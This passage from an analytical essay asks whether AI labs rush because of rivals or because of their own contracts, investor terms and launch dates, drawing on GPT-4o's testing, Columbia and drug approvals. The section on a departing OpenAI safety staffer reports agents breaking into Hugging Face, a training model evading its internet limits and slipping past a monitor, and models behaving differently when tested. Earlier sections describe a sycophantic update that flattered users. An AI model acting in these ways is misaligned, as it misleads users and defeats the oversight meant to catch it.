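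Amazon finished paying about five months after the announcement. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a short Chinese report on Amazon's quarterly filing of July 31, lists $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after the end of June. The hidden event would have obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained, so Amazon probably chose to make the partial purchase in the second quarter. OpenAI had not publicly filed for a listing by then either. Amazon may have chosen to pay the last $21.3 billion too, or the hidden event may have occurred in July. If Amazon chose to make both payments, the well-known milestone never gave OpenAI a deadline.

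The terms of Anthropic's two deals are less clear. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, describes Amazon's $25 billion as an addition to the $8 billion it had already invested. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock and $1.3 billion of its convertible notes, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊：第二季度向OpenAI的C轮优先股投资137亿美元，上半年累计287亿美元*. That is more than twice the $5 billion due at the start. Amazon may have been paying for milestones Anthropic had already reached, or buying shares outside the agreement.

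If the payments were tied to milestones, the targets can't have added much pressure to hurry. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and a company growing that fast would pass most sales targets without changing its plans. A lab can also meet a sales target by selling more of the models it already has. A target for a model's abilities would put more pressure on training, but neither Amazon nor Google has published one.

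SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut the total investment in OpenAI from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. At the time, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit that capped investors' profits. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the remainder in December. The deadline sped up legal work but did not require OpenAI to release any model sooner. It probably also helped the attorneys general of California and Delaware win concessions, including a safety committee with the power to halt a release, because they could have tried to block the plan and make OpenAI miss the deadline.

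AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for one cent a share. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs AMD chips that draw between one and six gigawatts of power. A large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, at which the full package would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI therefore has a reason to install more chips whether or not any other lab is doing so. It could use them to serve customers or test for safety, but they would also make a larger training run possible.

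### Paying for compute in advance

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the clearest view of what a lab owes for compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments were still growing as it prepared to list, and the one to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week.

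The total is about 13 times annualized revenue, but the payments stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 10, when the total had reached $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, the averages are:

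| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Share of annualized third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 104% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | 173% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | 44% |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it wouldn't cover the first year's compute, even before salaries. After that year, the average bill rises by two-thirds. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes this line and points out that most customers have made no similar commitment. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Customers'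 firm commitments came to about $10.8 billion in June, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers.

The suppliers would send the same bills even if every other lab had closed. Fixed bills also mean that a pause doesn't save money. Suppose safety staff want to postpone the next training run by two weeks, which would leave the chips idle. At $70.7 billion a year, all of Anthropic's compute costs about $2.7 billion for two weeks. The lab would save that money if it rented chips by the hour, but not under a contract that charges for unused capacity.

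A computing bill can push a lab to train sooner even though, as economists would point out, it is a sunk cost. The lab owes the money whether it trains or waits, so the bill shouldn't affect the decision. The lab's loss from waiting is whatever the chips would have produced. But managers have to explain idle chips to finance staff, who have to explain them to investors. The sunk-cost argument also fails when a company is short of cash, because it then needs revenue this quarter to pay this quarter's bill.

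Anthropic's computing contracts are less rigid than their total suggests. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver that capacity. If a data center opens a year late, Anthropic pays a year later. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, for chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could have left after paying less than $4 billion. The companies have since enlarged that contract.

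A lab that wanted to slow down could also give up its most expensive compute first. Anthropic, for example, could end its short-notice compute rentals. It spent $5.0 billion on them in the third quarter and told investors that they cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Without that expense, and with the same revenue, its $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of more than $4 billion.

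In one respect, a fixed computing contract is harder for a lab to escape when it has no rivals. A lab that slowed down alone would naturally look to sublet its unused chips. Subletting would work badly if every other lab had stopped, because the main customers for very large numbers of AI chips would have left the market.

### How long Anthropic could stand still

Anthropic has roughly $210 billion to meet these bills, ignoring fees and whatever it has spent or earned since June. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts its cash at $131.65 billion in the middle of 2026. Its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that went to the company, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows existing shareholders selling only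 about 3% of the shares on offer.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed flat at $67.8 billion a year and its costs other than compute were $15 billion a year, a rough guess. Under the computing contracts it had signed by November 2026, it would lose about $18 billion in the first year and $64 billion a year after that. It would run out of cash around September 2030, about $17 billion short of what it needed to reach 2031, when its average annual compute bill would fall to $30 billion and it would be profitable again. A lab this rich could therefore stop growing permanently and very nearly survive, and lenders would probably cover a shortfall that small.

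Anthropic would also need much less growth than it has had. Revenue of about $132 billion a year, a little less than double the third-quarter rate, would cover compute and other costs from late 2027 to 2030. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters like it would be enough. Growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and Anthropic expects it to slow further. Even so, a two-week delay that costs $140 million makes almost no difference to whether the company can pay for its computing contracts.

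The assumption of flat revenue fits some situations much better than others. If Anthropic stopped improving its models while OpenAI and Google released better ones, its customers could leave within weeks, and its cash would run out far sooner than the assumption implies. If all the labs stopped together, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and revenue might even rise as more businesses adopted existing models. The contracts would therefore be hardest to meet for a lab with active rivals, since without them the same lab could pay most of its bills by selling its existing models.

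At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic planned its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. He also said a lab can't simply buy less, because it has to arrange capacity years ahead and would lose customers to competitors if it had too little.

Having cash lets a lab wait, but its managers may not choose to. Among the early-stage drug companies, those with the most money were the most likely to continue developing a weak drug.

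If fixed computing bills put pressure on any lab to move faster, they should do so at OpenAI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing". In the third quarter, it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Its commitments to buy compute include $250 billion from Microsoft, under an October 2025 agreement, and $138 billion from Amazon. OpenAI could respond by launching products sooner, but it could also raise prices, borrow or renegotiate, and no public evidence connects the flat revenue to any particular launch date.

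### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic published its registration statement, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the statement that the company would not slow down alone. It was prepared to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other measures would have to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also identified the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

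This is good evidence that competitors cause most of the hurry, since in both cases Anthropic cites what other companies would do. But a registration statement is meant to sell shares, and few investors would want to buy into a company that promised to stop by itself. American law does punish companies that mislead investors in these filings, which makes an invented motive less likely. The statement probably reflects what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it doesn't show how they would behave without rivals.

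Anthropic also warned in the November 2 amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company must take as its models improve. Meeting it would bring extra safety requirements, which could slow the company down.

Self-accelerating research also makes the computing contracts matter more. When people do the research, a lab with spare chips may still have to wait for someone to think of an experiment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Once models can do the research, renting more chips in effect adds researchers, and a lab that has paid for years of computing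 in advance would leave that research capacity idle if it paused. The lab could use some of it for safety work if it trusted the models, but Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that misaligned models could undermine that work.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests, other people's interests, and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit and makes a costly delay easier to defend in court. It doesn't compel them to delay, because they decide how to strike the balance, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

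Investors have few votes. According to Anthropic, the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the company's "strategic business partners" mainly hold shares with no vote. An investor who wanted an earlier launch would have to rely on persuasion, or threaten to sell shares or withhold money. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board, and those employees also hold shares.

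### Investors who also sell compute

Investors might slow a reckless lab down, because a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares, and those who have held money back can refuse to pay it. The example of the drug companies suggests that this can work. But investors have to be able to tell that something is wrong, and they can see a launch much more easily than a skipped test. Like employees with shares, they also have nothing further to lose once the shares are worthless, even if the harm keeps growing. Anthropic warned in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

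The largest investors also have an interest in selling computing to the labs. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, observed that some of the companies collecting Anthropic's compute payments are also among its shareholders and lenders. Amazon is in the same position at OpenAI, where it has invested $50 billion and expects to receive $138 billion for cloud services. As a shareholder, Amazon should want OpenAI to avoid disasters, but as a supplier it wants OpenAI to use more chips. Because it paid the whole $50 billion so early, it can no longer withhold any of it.

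Having investors who also supply its computing could help a lab that wanted to slow down. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon and Google would lose money as both shareholders and suppliers, so they would have good reason to postpone its payments instead of forcing it to fail. They might ask for more shares in return.

Much of the money came in because of rivals. Investors put billions into labs partly because they feared missing the winner, and Amodei said the reason for buying compute early was that customers might otherwise go elsewhere. As with the five-year contract imagined earlier, the resulting bills could outlast the rivalry that led to them. Half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion falls due after 2030, though that half averages $30 billion a year, which would put little strain on a company with revenue close to today's.

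If every lab except Anthropic stopped training models, including Google DeepMind, Google would still have a financial interest in how fast Anthropic grew. It would still own part of the company, and its cloud business would still be collecting at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic.

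## Launch dates and team targets

Most of the dates that a lab's staff work towards carry no contractual penalty, unlike an investor's deadline. A manager picks them so that other people can plan, and could in principle pick others, but they can still cut safety evaluation short. Labs often choose an early date because of a rival, but a date can create pressure even without a rival.

### How a planning date hardens

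Suppose that in January a product manager proposes releasing a model on May 13. The date is a guess, and moving it to May 27 would take one email. Then engineers reserve chips to serve the model from that day, marketers book a hall and brief journalists, large customers plan products around the new model, and post-training staff promise to start their next project on May 14. By late April, a two-week delay is hard to arrange because all of these people, most of whom had no part in choosing the date, would have to change their plans.

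Evaluators have to check the version that the lab will release, so safety results arrive late in development. The lab therefore finds out whether it needs more time at the point when a delay would be most disruptive.

Planners usually leave some spare time between the end of the work and the launch, and the earliest stages get to use it first. An engineer who asks in March for another week to fix a training problem doesn't seem to be taking it from anyone, because the evaluators who will lose that week in May haven't started testing.

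A simple model shows how much slack the evaluators need. Suppose three stages of work come before a four-week safety evaluation. Each stage has a one-in-three chance of running two weeks late and otherwise finishes on time. The launch date doesn't move, so the evaluators get whatever time is left:

| Slack in the plan | Full four weeks of testing | Two weeks | No testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% | 26% |
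| Two weeks | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Four weeks | 96% | 4% | 0% |

A manager might plan for two weeks of slack because that is the average delay, but the evaluators would still lose time in about one launch in four. Protecting them almost every time takes four weeks of slack. On average half of that would go unused, and a busy lab can easily cut unused slack from its next plan.

A competitor can affect a launch date both when managers choose it and when someone later asks to move it. If a lab picks May because a rival has an event that month, and the rival shuts down in April, the lab still has a hall booked and customers waiting. The remaining pressure comes from the lab itself, but it ends with the launch unless another date follows closely.

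### GPT-4o's week of testing

The best-documented case of a launch date shortening safety evaluations is from OpenAI in the spring of 2024. GPT-4o, soon to become the model behind ChatGPT, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. That July, the Washington Post reported in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders.

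Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a celebration. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

A member of the preparedness team, speaking for the company, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had prepared for a date it didn't expect to move, holding dry runs and scheduling human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyze them.

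In April, the team and company leaders had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because OpenAI could then have responded to a bad result by switching versions instead of canceling the event. The plan would have helped less with an unclear result, because a tester who needs ten days to find out whether a problem is serious would have nothing alarming to report after seven.

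Employees had expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that the shortened testing week led OpenAI to release a dangerous one. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the launch. The company rated the model's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under the framework. It told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" but would allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, thought the problem was more general, describing a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, done "in service of meeting the shipping date".

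The Post didn't say why OpenAI's leaders chose May. They presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and someone at OpenAI very likely noticed the timing. If they meant to get ahead of Google, competition with a rival explains the date, but it doesn't fully explain why the testers had only a week. That also depended on when they received the finished model. The team had planned for "all systems go the moment we have the model", so the testers were probably waiting for it.

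### An update that testers doubted

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on April 25, 2025, and began reversing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

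OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no formal test for sycophancy. It relied on the users' reactions and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

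The A/B test was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI's measures in these tests include the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the company had just trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. A good score was therefore weak evidence that the testers' concerns were unfounded.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that a lab has hundreds of signals to check before a release like this one. A few testers' vague doubts can't easily outweigh hundreds of measurements. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* counted those doubts among several signs that OpenAI had released the update too early.

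OpenAI's account mentions no competitor or deadline. That omission proves little, because a company explaining its own mistake might prefer to describe it as a gap in testing. But competition would be a poor explanation for this decision. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in under a year, and users would hardly have left because one update to ChatGPT's personality came late. The account fits a lab where a launch goes ahead unless someone has quantitative evidence for stopping it. OpenAI promised to change that rule by letting problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative.

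### Code orange and code red

Competition was one explicit reason for OpenAI's urgency in the autumn of 2025. By then the company had made ChatGPT less sycophantic and added protections for vulnerable users, after several cases in which long conversations might have contributed to serious and sometimes fatal mental health crises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* recounts a New York Times report that executives declared a "code orange" in October, saying that ChatGPT faced intense competitive pressure and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Their goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

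That goal compared OpenAI with its own past, so its urgency came from the end-of-year deadline. It also meant that any safety measure that reduced usage would count directly against the target. Suppose the number of daily users was on course to rise by 6%, and a new safeguard would drive away 2% of them. The rise would then be just under 4%, and the team would miss its goal because of the safeguard. A manager could avoid that by postponing the safeguard until January, even if nobody thought the safeguard was a bad idea.

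On December 1, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he temporarily moved some of them between teams. He also wrote that a reasoning model due the following week beat Gemini 3, Google's latest. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the declaration came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best on several measures.

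Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company had declared such alarms before, when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic". His remark makes the alarm sound like an ordinary management tool. In a lab where departments bargain over staff and chips, an emergency lets the chief executive move both from one team to another without negotiating. A lab with no competitors might want such a tool too, but it would need a different reason to declare an emergency. Both alarms in late 2025 responded to competition, and they are the clearest cases here of rival-driven pressure.

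The code red also led OpenAI to postpone advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI moved staff from those projects to ChatGPT, so time pressure shifted toward ChatGPT but didn't necessarily increase overall.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). If those launches were spread over his whole time there, they averaged one every three and a half months. After resigning, he explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

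Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's central complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices, and he blamed the company's culture. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese summary of Robinson's essay, reports his view that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility.

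Much of the essay is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His main example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI strengthened its controls afterwards, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down, but it only alerted staff.

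Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had warned of a real risk that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argued that if this is true, labs have to stop relying on trial and error, because they may not get a second attempt.

Robinson proposed instead that AI companies run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Several safeguards would then have to fail before one person's mistake could cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work this way "but other people do", and that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or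 financial risk control. He also wanted a better science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, partly because models may already recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Engineers have known for decades how a reactor can fail, but a new AI model may fail in ways nobody has listed. Nuclear plants also have schedules, and they lose money every day they are closed for inspection. In late 2001, American regulators wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by December 31 so that inspectors could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that concern about the operator's costs had contributed heavily to the extension.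 Even so, a nuclear plant can't restart without approval from people who don't work for it.

In its reply, OpenAI said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company had recently held back two releases of a model called Astra. It delayed one in August because hackers might misuse it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved another that had failed its safety tests.

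Those decisions show that OpenAI can move a launch date when a danger is clear. They don't address Robinson's complaint about ordinary launches, where no test has produced a dramatic result and the lab has to decide how long to keep looking. Repeated launches also exhaust people. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, a researcher who trains language models says exhaustion makes them worse at spotting technical dead ends. An evaluator at the end of a sprint is probably also worse at spotting strange results. The essay attributes most of the overwork to competition and the fear of falling behind.

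Robinson's emphasis on culture supports the idea that labs create some of their own hurry, but he had a partial view because he worked at the end of each launch, when the shortage of time is most obvious. The people who had chosen the date months earlier may have been thinking about Google. Some online critics said that people who resign over safety should disclose how much stock they have sold. That would be useful to know, but it has little bearing on whether 12 launches were rushed.

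California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Proving this would not establish whether a schedule was responsible. A hurried timetable can lead to weak safeguards, but a lab could also have underestimated its agents. Court cases tend to bring out internal emails and plans, evidence that most arguments about launch dates lack.

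### Research goals with dates

OpenAI also sets dates for research. In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company might "totally fail" but that the public ought to know about the goals. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

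A research goal is easier to postpone than a launch date, because nobody has booked a venue and no customer is waiting. It is also easier to claim as met. No standard test separates an intern from a slightly worse assistant, so a lab that was running late could lower its standard without cutting any safety work. Such a goal is therefore a softer deadline than a contract with an investor.

An internal deadline could create pressure that outsiders would not see. A lab can use an automated researcher internally for months before releasing anything. If the goal is to have one working by March 2028, the most important safety evaluation must happen before internal use begins, and no public launch or system card marks that point. Managers would also have a reason to give the project more chips each time it fell behind.

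The goal would still stand if every rival stopped, since it refers only to OpenAI's own plans. If there are rivals, announcing it may speed them up too. In Richardson's equation, a lab responds to how fast it believes its competitor is moving, and it can easily base that belief on a published date.

### The space shuttle and February 19, 2004

NASA provides a well-investigated example of a deadline set without a competitor. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, includes a discussion of schedule pressure and of one date in particular.

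NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. No other country was trying to finish a similar station first, and Russia, the rival of the 1960s, was a partner in this one. The pressure came from NASA's funders. The station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House had in effect put the agency on probation. Launching Node 2 on time would show that NASA could keep its promises. Headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

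Meeting the launch date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. When flights slipped, the schedule lost its spare time, and managers looked to holidays and extra shifts for more. Columbia flew a science mission that didn't visit the station, but a long delay to any shuttle could hold up later flights.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had come off and struck a booster rocket on another flight. Managers assigned a study of the problem rather than classing it as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve before the next launch. The shuttle flew twice more before the results were due, and Columbia was destroyed on the second of those flights.

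Engineers who had seen film of the foam strike on Columbia wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The manager who chaired the mission's meetings was also due to help manage the next launch, which would have to wait if the foam was dangerous. The Board concluded that the program was concerned mostly about the strike's threat to the schedule, not to the shuttle. It described an agency "accepting more and more risk in order to stay on schedule".

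The Board was more cautious about how much the date had contributed to the accident. It judged that the date had influenced many decisions before the launch and might well have subtly affected how managers handled the foam. Foam had also come off many times without disaster, and NASA's safety staff had little independence, so managers might have dismissed the problem under any schedule. The case does show that a date can become this important without a race, since the original reason for this one was to prove that NASA was well managed.

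### Approvals before the holidays

Columbia was one accident, and investigators who know a disaster has happened can find warning signs in almost any organization. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, avoids this problem by comparing many decisions. It examines when regulators in several countries approved new drugs, and reports of harm once patients were taking them.

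Approvals rose sharply in December, at the ends of months and just before major national holidays. Regulators had no quotas or bonuses tied to those dates. The American government's financial year ends in September, so the budget doesn't explain the December rise. Seasonal effects are also an unlikely explanation, because holidays fall at different times in different countries. Cohen, Gurun and Li concluded that officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

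Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more reported side effects than others, including more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The problems were worst among the drugs that were reviewed most quickly, which suggests that hurried checking was at least partly to blame, though regulators may also have happened to receive riskier drugs at those times.

Research on formal deadlines supports the same conclusion. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies and committed to reviewing their applications by a target date. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues estimated in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before that date had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8. Agency officials disputed the data. In a larger 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again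 found more safety problems with drugs approved just before the deadline. They suggested that the deadlines might have impaired the last stage of deliberation.

A drug regulator has no rival that could approve a medicine first and take its place, so this evidence bears directly on pressure that an organization creates for itself. It also concerns checking, which is the part of a lab's work most at risk. But drug reviewers handle a steady stream of applications and may come to treat them as a backlog to clear, while an evaluator who tests a major model every few months has more reason to treat each one as a significant event.

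Nobody could repeat the study on AI labs yet, because they have had too few launches. Suppose six of the 12 launches Robinson worked on were rushed, and serious problems followed four of those but only one of the other six. Even if rushing made no difference, a split at least that unfavorable to the rushed launches would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

### What deadlines are good for

Without dates, some work never ends, because a team can always find another feature to add or test to run. People also tend to put off tedious work for as long as they can. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested the effect of deadlines by paying students to proofread three texts over three weeks. The students earned money for each error they found and lost some for each day they were late. Students with weekly deadlines found more errors and handed in less work late than those with a single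 deadline at the end.

Proofreading has a lot in common with safety evaluation, and the experiment suggests that deadlines can make people more careful if they apply to the checking. A lab would probably learn more by requiring evaluators to finish one group of tests each week, on whatever version of the model existed, than by leaving all the testing until the end. GPT-4o's schedule was a problem because the deadline applied to the launch, so the checks had to fit into whatever time remained.

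Frequent launch dates can also reduce pressure. In 2010, Google began releasing a new version of its Chrome browser every six weeks. One stated aim was to reduce the pressure on engineers to "make" a release, because a feature that wasn't ready could go into the next version. Google could change what it released without moving the date, much as in OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o. The sycophantic update could similarly have waited ten weeks for the next update. This works less well for a lab's most important model, which may be the only reason for the event.

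The strongest case for releasing early is that a lab learns from systems in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI will improve through a series of increasingly useful systems rather than in one sudden jump, and that learning from the current system is how to make the next one safe. The sycophancy episode partly supports this. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, and ordinary use exposed it within two days. Another month of the same tests would probably have missed it too, because none of them measured sycophancy.

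OpenAI contrasted this policy with its treatment of GPT-2, a language model it had at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and later led the company's policy research, objected to this account. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version and sharing what it had learned at each step. Brundage considered this an early example of iterative deployment. His larger worry was that OpenAI seemed to be implying that people needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

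Learning from use is therefore a weak defense of any particular launch date. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o two weeks later, it would have learned the same things from its users two weeks later. Delay does much more harm if labs will soon build dangerous models anyway, because time spent with a weaker model is then a chance to prepare. But preparing requires leaving enough time between launches to study what went wrong, which is difficult for a company that moves its staff to the next model immediately after a launch.

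## What weapons programs did when the rival was missing

No AI lab has ever lost all its rivals, so nobody knows from experience what one would do. Some weapons programs came close to that position. Their leaders believed they were racing an enemy, and later evidence suggested that the enemy had stopped, had hardly started or was far behind. If the rival caused the hurry, that evidence should have slowed the programs. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because wars ended, presidents changed and new enemies appeared at around the same time.

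### The atomic bomb without Germany

The American atomic bomb project was hurrying before anyone knew whether it had a rival. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt, "We may be engaged in a race toward realization" (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). But he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had "taken no definite steps toward finding out". Two days later Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

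Germany decided against a bomb program in June 1942. Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?* that German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Americans didn't learn of the decision until late 1944, and until then they mistakenly believed they were in a race.

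In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the German physicists had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, had joined the project because he feared Germany would build one. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that once it was evident that Germany had given up, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They accepted that their file was worthless but still made him keep his reason for leaving secret, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland.

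According to Belfield, no other scientist resigned. Rotblat later explained why colleagues who shared his original motive had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work. Curiosity and career worries can exist without a rival, and both are easy to imagine in an AI lab.

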